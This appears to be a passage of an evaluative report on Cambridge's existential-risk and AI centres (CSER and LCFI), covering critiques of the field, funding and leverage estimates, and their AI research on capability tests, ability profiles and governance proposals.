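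They borrow an image to explain why connections can both protect and endanger people. If you tie together 100 ladders leaning against a wall, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade works similarly. A country with a bad harvest can import grain, but the failure of a major exporter hurts everyone who buys from it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how a disturbance caused by AI could spread through networks, compound, and push whole systems past a critical threshold. If that is a likely route to disaster, someone who studies fragile power grids or food markets is also working on AI risk.

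But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that interconnection does not by itself show that failures will spread, because spare infrastructure, emergency institutions and alternative suppliers can contain them. It adds that people could gradually and permanently lose power to AI without a local accident setting off a chain of failures. A donor who is mainly worried about that outcome would learn little from research on volcanoes.

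The theory is also hard to turn into decisions. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete causal model, and argue that nobody can know the full state of a system this complex. The framework can help a funder notice neglected dangers, but it doesn't show whether the next million pounds would do more good spent on backup food supplies or on alignment.

A more modest benefit of breadth is that people who work on one risk can learn from the history of another. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023), Lalitha Sundaram of CSER compared how biologists and AI researchers have governed themselves. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, after voluntarily pausing some of their experiments. AI researchers met there in 2017 and produced 23 principles. Sundaram warns against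 treating the 1975 meeting as a model. About 150 molecular biologists attended but only one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. She thinks the AI community has found other useful tools, such as a major conference's requirement from 2020 that authors discuss the effects of their work on society. This is a practical lesson for AI governance, though a historian outside a centre for existential risk could have drawn it too.

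CSER has clearly contributed to the wider field. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and grouped them by shared references. AI had the most publications, with climate change a close second. The paper named CSER as one of four institutions where many of the most prolific authors worked, but three of the paper's nine co-authors were at CSER, and the database could not separate a centre's output from its university's. Some groups of documents shared very few references, and the paper recommended more work across the different risks. This suggests that the combined study of risks that CSER argues for is still uncommon.

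### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of CSER, published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. They argued that the study of existential risk depended too heavily on one set of values and a small group of rich donors.

*Democratising Risk* begins by describing what it calls the techno-utopian approach, which it finds in the field's most influential texts. The approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, so they count the creation of more happy people as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the far future. Bostrom's definition of existential risk reflects these beliefs, because it treats a permanent failure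 to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, even a billion years of fair and sustainable living would be a catastrophe if there were no major technological progress.

Cremer and Kemp then argue that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. The field's money also came from a narrow group. They mention that Tallinn co-founded CSER and that Elon Musk sat on its advisory board, and calculate that Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on AI risks by December 2021. They accept that an unpopular belief may be true, but object that relying on one uncommon view is dangerous when the decisions affect everyone and nobody knows which moral theory is right.

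Cremer and Kemp next claim that these values influence what researchers recommend. The philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but he recommended research on aligned AI over delaying or stopping the technology. Cremer and Kemp observe that researchers in the field are often more willing to stop dangerous biological research. One explanation they offer is that advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian vision of the future, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

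They also criticise the field's method, and this criticism most directly supports a broad centre. They argue that researchers who ask whether one hazard could kill everyone will favour speculative dangers, because it is easier to tell a complete story about a machine that nobody has built than about climate change, where far more data constrain the story. They would instead ask how much an event adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they might respond.

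The last premise is that people can use fear of extinction to justify harmful remedies. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance, with every citizen wearing cameras and microphones, as a way to protect civilisation from technologies that could destroy it. Cremer and Kemp reply that governments have often abused emergency powers, and that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack.

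They propose that researchers separate the study of extinction from the ethics of the far future, state their assumptions openly, and adopt methods from climate science and disaster research. They also propose that the field recruit people with more varied views and that citizens' assemblies consider its policy recommendations. Kemp has made a similar argument in his climate research. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, he, Xu and colleagues wrote that assessments of catastrophic climate risk should feed into open democratic deliberation.

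If Cremer and Kemp are right, Sempere measured loyalty to a contested outlook as well as usefulness when sorting CSER's staff by their fit with longtermist priorities. But their paper does not defend CSER, which depended on some of the donors they worried about.

### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

The first dispute was about whether Cremer and Kemp had been free to publish. In a forum post about the paper, also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, and several funders replied that it was not. The philosopher Will MacAskill offered to help fund critical work, and a commenter wrote that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for Open Philanthropy. But outsiders cannot see how funders choose between applications, and the fear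 can discourage criticism even if no funder would retaliate.

A commenter called Rubi thought the paper described the techno-utopian approach accurately but argued against it poorly, because it covered too much and ignored obvious replies. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why this would work better than bans, but they had not presented the case for it. Rubi also asked how a democratic process would represent future generations, who cannot vote.

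Cremer and Kemp replied that they had set out to list unanswered questions, not to refute the techno-utopian approach, and that a critique of a whole approach had to be broad. They added that Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the paper polemical and had advised them to concentrate on one part, but also to compare the approach with its alternatives. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the same discussion that he had seen only a draft and expected the published version to be much better.

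Rubi was right that a paper calling a policy unproven should explain why its supporters believe in it. But this omission barely weakens the paper's argument about method, which relies on established practice in disaster research. Some of its reviewers raised a more serious objection, denying that a single techno-utopian approach exists or dominates the field. CSER itself is some evidence for their view, if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that much of the centre does not share techno-utopian ideas.

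### The effects of AI on people now

Much of LCFI's work can be justified without a theory of catastrophe. One of its main programmes, initially run with the Royal Society, studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four common hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope that machines will free them from work but fear becoming obsolete. In a survey of the British public the same year, published as *Scary Robots*, Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal found that only two of eight common stories about AI, that it would make life easier and that it would extend life, caused more excitement than concern.

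The work on race and gender is more critical of the technology. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argued that films, stock images, robots and virtual assistants mostly portray intelligent machines as white, and that this could worsen bias and distort ideas about who stands to gain or lose from AI. With funding from the philanthropist Christina Gaw, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth examined hiring software in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022) and rejected vendors' claims that it can remove race and gender from hiring decisions. An applicant who loses a job to faulty software is harmed regardless of what happens with superintelligence.

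LCFI also extended its research on stories beyond the English-speaking world, with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind. *Imagining AI* (2023), a book edited by Cave and Dihal, collects studies of how people picture intelligent machines in regions including Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Cave does not see this work as a rival to AI safety. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), he and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division between the near-term and long-term camps a mistake and urged more attention to the connections between them. Some tension remains, because *The Whiteness of AI* suggests that prominent fears about AI may reflect the worries of the privileged people who voice them. The two kinds of research also compete for money and staff, even when the researchers respect each other's work.

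### What the Leverhulme Trust asked for

The Leverhulme Trust, whose purpose was academic, had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". In *Picking winners* (2015), a blogger who had helped applicants with the call complained that the Trust wanted a centre so new that it had no equivalent in the world, yet also realistic. *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding* (Smith, 2017) reports that applicants in the next round could choose their subject but had to show that a centre would add significant value beyond what a smaller project could achieve.

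LCFI fitted this description well when it began. Few universities had brought philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists together to study AI on that scale, and LCFI's later research was varied. It seems to have done the kind of work the Trust paid for, but it is much less clear whether it produced the step-change in understanding that the Trust wanted. Gardam's testimonial shows that LCFI influenced the design of another institute, but not that it changed how scholars understand AI. Research on AI ethics also grew rapidly at many universities after 2016, and LCFI may have led that growth or merely been an early part of it.

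The whole case for judging the centres by a broader standard has the same problem. If a centre has several purposes, its research on climate change or film is not a waste of money simply because it does little for AI safety, but it could still be poor or cost too much. A defender who counts work on every subject as a success also leaves no way for a centre to fail.

CSER's broad purpose is also no defence against Larks's comparison with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose purpose is equally broad. Jehn and colleagues found that Seth Baum, who leads the smaller institute, was one of the field's two most published authors. A count of papers is weak evidence of their quality, but CSER's defenders would need to show what it achieved with its larger budget.

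## How much further money Tallinn's gift brought in

Tallinn paid for very little of CSER's budget. He co-founded the centre in 2012 with "close to $200,000", according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a Winter 2018 profile in Popular Science. By Cambridge's count, the two centres went on to attract more than £20 million, roughly 150 times his gift. The gift did not necessarily cause any of that income. If it caused even a small part, Tallinn got a lot of research for his money, although Larks may be right that much of it was not about AI.

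The $200,000 figure is uncertain. The magazine's writer spent time with Tallinn in Cambridge and probably got the figure from him or from CSER, but gave no source. Tallinn's yearly overviews of his giving start in 2020, too late to check it. The magazine also called the sum an "initial outlay", so he may have given more before the first research grants came in. A second gift of the same size would halve any estimate of how much further money each dollar of his brought in.

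By then Tallinn was giving money to 11 organisations, including CSER. Popular Science reported that he had given more than $600,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and more than $310,000 to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the two groups that Larks preferred to CSER.

### From the seed to the Leverhulme grant

Tallinn's gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and time to write grant applications. It also bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In January 2013 CSER's founders and the institute applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", which would have paid for CSER's first research team. According to a CSER funding update, the council ranked the bid highly but rejected it in the final round.

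The same update announced two more donors, who agreed to pay for another year of events, network-building and grant-writing. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists. Victoria Elenowitz managed a fund for start-up companies in New York and had already worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. It is unclear whether Tallinn's gift brought in extra money for work on these risks in either case. Wage might well have given to another group working on them, and some of the credit for Elenowitz's gift belongs to the university.

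Substantial research money did not arrive until 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute awarded £1 million jointly to CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute for work on AI policy and technical questions, according to CSER's *1 million grant for research into long term impact*. A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation began in October, and the Leverhulme award followed in December.

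Tallinn's gift plausibly led to the Leverhulme grant, because it paid to set up CSER, where Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price developed the proposal. Without CSER, probably nobody at Cambridge would have had the job of raising money for research on the future of AI.

Trinity College Cambridge wrote that CSER and the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities both "played pivotal roles" in the proposal. In the news release that Ó hÉigeartaigh circulated, Price said that so ambitious a bid could not have succeeded without the humanities centre. By 2015 other donors were also funding CSER, so Tallinn's money may not have paid for the months in which its staff wrote the bid.

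### What the two centres received

The most reliable figures come from the funders. Templeton World Charity Foundation publishes the size and dates of its grants, including a second one in *A Science of Global Risk*. The Isaac Newton Trust, which funds research at Cambridge, lists a grant towards CSER's salaries in *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018).

Some of the other figures are second-hand. The EA Forum's reference entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* gives a total for CSER's income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to Tallinn and other donors. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI* records a later grant from the same fund to AI: Futures and Responsibility, the centres' joint programme. The least reliable figure is for a gift to LCFI from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. It comes from village.do, a company database that lists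 this gift as LCFI's only funding and so omits the Leverhulme grant.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Recipient and purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Close to $200,000 | 2012 | Setting up CSER | Popular Science |
| Future of Life Institute | £1 million, shared with Oxford | 2015 | CSER, for research on AI | CSER |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | October 2015 to September 2018 | CSER, for research on extreme technological risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
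| Leverhulme Trust | Up to £10 million, shared with the spokes | Ten years from 2016 | LCFI | Leverhulme Trust |
| Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 | Five years, agreed March 2018 | CSER, for salaries | Isaac Newton Trust |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | December 2019 to November 2022 | CSER, for research on global risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | More than $200,000 | By June 2022 | CSER | EA Forum (second-hand) |
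| Stiftung Mercator | $2.2 million | March 2022 | LCFI | village.do (second-hand) |
| Future of Life Institute | $1 million | About 2023 | CSER, including the director's post | Future of Life Institute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $280,000 | 2024 | AI: Futures and Responsibility | Longterm Wiki (second-hand) |

The grants made before Cambridge wrote its statement for REF 2021 total about £15 million at the 2015 exchange rate of about $1.50 to the pound. Cambridge's total of more than £20 million therefore includes at least £5 million from elsewhere, probably much of it private gifts. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked ten funders by name for supporting CSER from 2019 to 2024, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation and an environmental charity, the Grantham Foundation. They gave no amounts.

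The Isaac Newton Trust strongly endorsed CSER with a grant larger than all the others agreed at that meeting combined. Those other grants totalled about £424,000 and went mostly to science and medicine. The trust usually requires recipients to find matching money, which CSER raised from philanthropists and foundations. This makes the credit harder to divide, because either the trust's grant or the donors' money could have helped bring in the other.

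### Calculating the leverage

Leverage is the further money that an early gift brought in and that would not otherwise have gone to the same purpose. Estimating it takes three numbers for each later grant:

- *A*, the amount of the grant
- *p*, the chance that the money would not otherwise have gone to this purpose
- *s*, the share of the credit that belongs to the seed

Multiply the three together for each grant, add up the results, and divide by the size of the seed, *S*:

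Leverage = (*A*₁*p*₁*s*₁ + *A*₂*p*₂*s*₂ + …) ÷ *S*

If a later $1 million grant had a 50% chance of going to the same purpose anyway, and a tenth of the credit for it belonged to the seed gift, the gift would have brought in $50,000 of new money. That is a quarter of a $200,000 seed gift. If these fractions add up to more than 1 across all later grants, the seed gift brought in more new money than it cost.

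For Cambridge, this section treats the purpose as research on existential risk and the long-term effects of AI. Four well-documented grants came from funders with no known tie to Tallinn: about $15 million from the Leverhulme Trust, $4.35 million in two grants from the Templeton foundation, and about $1 million from the Isaac Newton Trust. The percentages in the next table are guesses chosen to cover a wide range of opinion.

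| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Leverhulme and Newton money was new to the purpose | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that the Templeton money was new to the purpose | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Share of the credit due to the seed | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| New money credited to the seed | $8.9 million | $3.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Leverage | 45 | 15 | 2.6 |

The middle case includes 80 per cent of the $16 million ($12.8 million) and half of the $4.35 million (about $2.2 million), for a total of $15 million. A fifth of that total is $3 million, or 15 times the seed funding.

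The leverage depends far more on the seed's share of the credit than on the chances. With the share at 20 per cent, moving the chances from their low to their high values raises the leverage only from about 10 to 18. With the chances at their middle values, moving the share from 5 to 50 per cent raises the leverage from about 4 to 37. The seed was so small that, even with the low chances, it brought in more new money than it cost if it deserves 2 per cent of the credit.

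### How far to trust the estimate

Without the Leverhulme grant, the leverage in the middle case falls from 15 to 3. The grant was new money for AI but not for research as a whole, since the Leverhulme Trust would probably otherwise have funded another centre similar to the other winners, which studied forensic science, new materials and climate change mitigation. The grant therefore adds no leverage for someone who values research on all these subjects equally, but for Tallinn almost all of it was new money.

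Because so much depended on one competition, luck played a large part. The European Research Council had already turned down an ambitious bid from much the same people. Anyone judging whether Tallinn's gift was a wise decision in 2012 should weight the Leverhulme money by the probability of winning it, which was well below 100%.

Price and Rees deserve a large share of the credit. Price was the named lead on the first Templeton grant, the Newton grant and LCFI itself, and Rees led the second Templeton project. Funders may have been backing two eminent Cambridge professors more than an organisation started with Tallinn's money. But Rees had published a book on catastrophic risk in 2003 and nine years passed without a centre, so something Tallinn contributed in 2012 seems to have made the difference.

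The later funding might have come without Tallinn's gift. Tallinn had won Price over in a taxi before he gave anything to Cambridge. Wage and Elenowitz were willing to give soon afterwards, which suggests that Price and Rees could have found $200,000 elsewhere once they had decided to set up a centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the humanities centre and the researchers who agreed to lead LCFI's spokes also deserve some of the credit, and the shares cannot total more than 100 per cent. It is therefore hard to defend crediting the seed gift with half of the later funding. Between 5 and 20 per cent seems more reasonable, which gives a leverage of about 4 to 15 with the middle chances.

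Money from funders linked to Tallinn should not count as leverage on his gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its 2025 grant round for "Funder Jaan Tallinn", according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the twelve people who evaluated applications in that round, a year after his own programme had received money through the fund. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations, lists Tallinn and the fund as donors to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another of the funders that CSER thanked. These later gifts are better counted as part of his spending on the centres. If the fund's $480,000 all came from Tallinn, his known spending rises to $680,000 and the middle estimate falls to about 4. That figure is probably too low, because most of this money arrived after the large grants and could not have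 helped to win them.

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, but the money for its 2015 grant came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The grant still does not count as further money brought in by Tallinn's gift, because it came from a programme for AI safety research, and another AI safety project would almost certainly have received the money if Cambridge and Oxford had not.

The estimate is lower still for a donor who cares only about AI. The published outputs of the second Templeton grant include work on climate change, population and AI in farming. If about half of the money went on the risks of AI, a share close to Larks's guess for CSER in 2017, the middle figure falls from 15 to between 7 and 8. Tallinn might object to leaving out the other work. He told Popular Science that CSER's other subjects were "really just gateway drugs" that could draw people towards his worry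 about AI.

A high ratio would not show that Tallinn chose well, since the same $200,000 might also have attracted money to an alignment group. A dollar spent on AI ethics or volcanoes may also have been worth much less to him than a dollar spent on alignment. If it was worth a tenth as much, the $3 million implied by a leverage of 15 would be worth only as much to him as $300,000 for alignment.

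### After the Leverhulme grant

Lasting support would be the strongest sign of leverage, because it would keep paying for research without another large gift. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that LCFI would aim to add longer-lasting funding to the Leverhulme money. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* called the grant the centre's core funding and dated the launch to October 2016, so the grant's ten years ended in October 2026.

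Nothing of similar size appears to have replaced it. The University of Cambridge names no successor grant on its page for potential donors, where the public can also give by direct debit. If village.do is right, the Mercator gift came in 2022, while the Leverhulme money was still arriving, and so added to it. Cambridge nevertheless seems to expect LCFI to continue. It appointed Adams as a research professor as well as executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, though the announcement does not include the post's source of funding.

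CSER has had longer to become permanent. When it secured funding for 2019 to 2024, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote that it was changing from a "start-up" into an established part of the university. Yet in 2024 a permanent director's post still depended on the success of the new master's course. Feder reports that the course's first students are moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks. A degree can bring in fees every year without a new appeal to a foundation, so teaching is probably either centre's most dependable income now. But fees must first cover the cost of teaching, and are unlikely to pay for research on the scale of the Leverhulme grant.

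## What AI research the two centres produced

Most of the centres' documented funding went to LCFI, whose clearest result in AI research is a new way to measure what AI systems can do. Both centres also wrote about AI governance, often in large teams with people from AI companies and other universities. They did very little technical work on alignment.

### Testing AI with animal experiments

By 2019 AI systems could beat the best human players at Go and many video games. But developers usually trained and tested a system on the same game, so a high score was little evidence of how it would handle anything new. Researchers in LCFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme borrowed a solution from psychologists who study animals. To test a crow, for example, these psychologists might hide food where only a bird with a particular ability is likely to find it. They often count only the first attempt,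 so that practice cannot explain success.

Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory on this principle, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019). The agent is a sphere in a small fenced arena. It can move forwards or backwards and turn, and it sees through a single camera. The experimenter can add food, walls, ramps, transparent tubes and pushable boxes. In one test, food sits inside a transparent tube whose open ends face away from the agent. The agent must first move away from the food to reach it, so one that has only learned to head for food will run into the side of the tube.

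The team then held a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, with support from the company GoodAI. Crosby, Beyret and Halina wrote in their announcement that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and "it is now time to tackle the easy ones". Competitors could train their agents in any arena they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a four-month competition in which 60 teams took part. It had 900 tests in 12 categories, and even the easy tests were too hard for the entrants. The paper compares them with a simple program that moved towards food-coloured pixels and away from the colours of harmful objects. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in five of the categories, counting only entrants that beat the simple program overall.

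| Task | Simple program | Average entrant | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two arms of a maze | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Going round an obstacle to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Predicting where falling food will land | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Remembering food that has gone out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Using an object as a tool | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The falling-food result shows why unfamiliar tests are useful. Many agents did worse than the simple program because they did not recognise food in the top half of their view. They had presumably trained with food on the ground, and so had learned where food usually was rather than what it looked like.

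Researchers have continued to use the arena. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) covers a later version and describes a library that includes over 12,000 tests of memory for hidden objects. It also lists work by others who used the arena to design learning systems or to model how animals learn. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), language models steered the agent, and 59 children did better than the models at every level of difficulty. AI has improved so much since 2024 that this result is no guide to the best current models.

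Researchers outside Cambridge led the original project. Matthew Crosby and Benjamin Beyret, who were first authors on the two papers, worked at Imperial College London, and José Hernández-Orallo worked in Valencia. The Cambridge authors were Lucy Cheke, a psychologist, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, who probably supplied much of the knowledge of animal experiments. But all six authors listed LCFI as an affiliation and credited the Leverhulme grant. The leadership later moved to Cambridge, where Konstantinos Voudouris was in the psychology department.

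Animal-AI is the line of research least likely to have appeared without LCFI. It needed engineers, a psychologist and a philosopher from three universities, the kind of team the Leverhulme Trust wanted to fund. Voudouris and colleagues compared it with ten other virtual environments and found that none of the ten served both AI researchers and animal psychologists. They built Animal-AI themselves, but other researchers can easily check the comparison.

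Its value for AI safety is less clear. Better tests can reveal that a system is less capable than it seems, but they also give developers something to aim for. Crosby and colleagues hoped that solving their tests would be "an important milestone on the path towards general intelligence". A donor who fears highly capable AI might see that as a drawback.

### How an ability profile works

Language models made the measurement problem more urgent. If a model solves 79.8 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, a user still cannot tell which problems it will get right. The score also depends on how hard the problems are. Hernández-Orallo, now LCFI's director of research, has worked with Cheke, John Burden and others on replacing such scores with a profile of a system's abilities.

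Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, set out a method called ADeLe for doing this. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Nature* under the same title. The method has four steps:

1. The team wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.
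2. The language model GPT-4o scored 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests on every scale. Five people scored a sample, and GPT-4o's scores agreed well with their consensus.
3. The AI system under study answers all the questions. For each scale, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure probably reflects a lack of that particular ability.
4. They plot the system's success rate against the level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. Its ability is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success.

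The curve in the fourth step has this form:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success, *d* is the demand of the question, *a* is the system's ability and *k* is how steeply *P* falls as *d* rises. When *d* equals *a*, *P* is one half.

For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the selected questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its average would drop below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change its ability score either. This is an advantage over statistical methods that infer abilities by comparing many systems, because their results shift whenever new models come out.

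Profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek correctly answered 90.5 per cent of the questions on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3 per cent on another. Its ability was 4.5 for working with numbers and 4.3 for logic. The typical question on the easier test required only 2 for numbers and 1 for logic, while questions on the harder test often required 4 or 5. Researchers who claimed that AI could reason and those who denied it may therefore both have described their tests correctly.

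### How well the profiles predict

The team also trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's scores. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. The program scored about 84 per cent on familiar kinds of question, 81 per cent on new tasks and 75 per cent on entirely new tests. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text did about as well on familiar questions but scored 79 per cent on new tasks.

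This improvement is useful but not dramatic. Microsoft's web page on the research, *ADeLe*, gives an "accuracy" of about 88 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This is probably the same ranking measure, which was 88.2 per cent for GPT-4o on familiar questions. It doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the predictions were right, and it doesn't apply to new tests.

The team also found that none of the 20 existing tests measured only what its designers claimed. For instance, a test of medical calculation mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. The researchers chose the thresholds for this judgement themselves, and more tests would pass if the thresholds were more lenient.

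The profiles in the *Nature* paper are already dated. They cover 15 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Telling stronger models apart requires harder questions. The scales also cover only text, although AI systems now often act as agents that use a computer for hours. Hernández-Orallo reports on his website that he is working with Cheke and Lorenzo Pacchiardi at LCFI on a test for data-science agents, which Open Philanthropy funds, and with Microsoft Research Asia on a new project called AgentGuard.

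The more basic limit for AI safety is that a profile measures what a system can do, not what it tends to do. A hospital could use a profile to see that it shouldn't rely on a model for a certain task, and a company could use profiles to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. But a highly capable model with harmful aims would still get a good profile. Zhou and colleagues invited others to add scales for tendencies and values, and Hernández-Orallo has given talks on measuring them.

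Other researchers have begun to use the method. *Scales++* (2025), a paper on making testing cheaper by choosing small sets of questions, uses 16 of the 18 scales to describe each question. It leaves out the two that measure how unusual and how long a question is.

Accounts of who led the research conflict. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the University of Cambridge led it. Microsoft credits its own researchers, working with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València, and does not mention Cambridge. Seven of the 25 authors on the 2025 version listed LCFI as an affiliation, including the first two and Hernández-Orallo, the paper's contact, which supports Cambridge's claim to a large share of the work. But Lexin Zhou, the first author, also listed Microsoft and Valencia, and had moved to Princeton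 by 2026.

Some version of the profiles would probably have appeared without LCFI. Hernández-Orallo published a book on measuring natural and artificial intelligence in 2017, while based in Valencia. The scales build on an earlier list of abilities that he and others had used to study AI and jobs. Microsoft also supported the research with a grant. LCFI probably contributed by bringing him together with psychologists such as Cheke and by employing several of the people who did the work.

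### Three papers on governing AI

The centres' best-known paper on competition in AI came entirely from Cambridge. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated three dangers:

- Talk of a race is harmful even if nobody is racing, because it encourages secrecy and makes rivals look like enemies.
- A real race would reward developers for cutting corners on safety.
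- Victory in a race could give one company or country too much power.

"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good, and argued that researchers should challenge the language of a race as well as warn against racing. Oxford researchers had already modelled how competition could lead developers to neglect safety, so that part of the argument would have existed without the paper. The attention to language was more original and suited a centre that also studied stories about AI. But the paper proposed a change of attitude rather than a rule that a government could adopt, and politicians and company leaders have continued to talk about winning a race.

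*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) was more practical. AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could not check whether the companies followed them. The paper proposed ten ways to make this possible. Miles Brundage of OpenAI was the first author, and the 58 others included people from companies, universities and charities. Two of the five main authors, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, were Cambridge researchers.

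Institutions have since adopted versions of several of the ideas:

| Proposal | Later example |
|---|---|
| Audits by outside organisations | New York City began enforcing a rule in 2023 that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave | OpenAI brought in outside testers before it released GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Rewards for finding bias or safety flaws | Twitter held a competition in 2021 to find bias in its image-cropping software |
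| Sharing reports of AI incidents | The Partnership on AI launched a public database in 2020 |
| Records of how a system was built and used | The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a requirement for high-risk systems to keep logs |
| Computing power for academics | The United States began a pilot programme in 2024 |

The other four proposals were research on how AI systems reach their decisions, methods for protecting private data, more secure chips, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

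Later practice matches the proposals well, but this is weak evidence of influence. Audits came from finance, and red-teaming and bounties from computer security, and many people wanted to apply them to AI. Hernández-Orallo was one of GPT-4's testers, according to his website, so LCFI helped carry out one of the ideas as well as recommend it. Without Avin and Belfield, OpenAI would probably still have published a similar report, perhaps with less detail or fewer academic supporters.

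*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) argued that governments could regulate AI through the chips that developers need. Data and software are easy to copy and hide. Advanced chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and only a few companies can make them. The paper described three uses of this fact:

- Governments could see who was building powerful AI, for example through an international registry of chips.
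- They could steer resources towards beneficial projects, such as by giving academics access to computing power.
- They could enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run.

The paper also warned that such controls could invade privacy, slow useful work and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

Several governments had acted on the same reasoning before the paper came out. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A presidential order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. European negotiators agreed in December 2023 to impose extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and these took effect in 2025. The paper cannot have caused these decisions,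 but it gave officials a fuller account of the options and risks.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" had 19 authors. The first two were Girish Sastry of OpenAI and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Belfield was third, Avin was also an author, and two others came from elsewhere in Cambridge. Sastry and Heim already specialised in the subject, so the main argument would very probably have appeared without the two centres.

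### AI: Futures and Responsibility

The centres' joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, continues this work on governance. Its researchers look for measures that would do good in many possible futures, because nobody knows how AI will develop. They also use what they call participatory approaches, in which people explore possible futures together.

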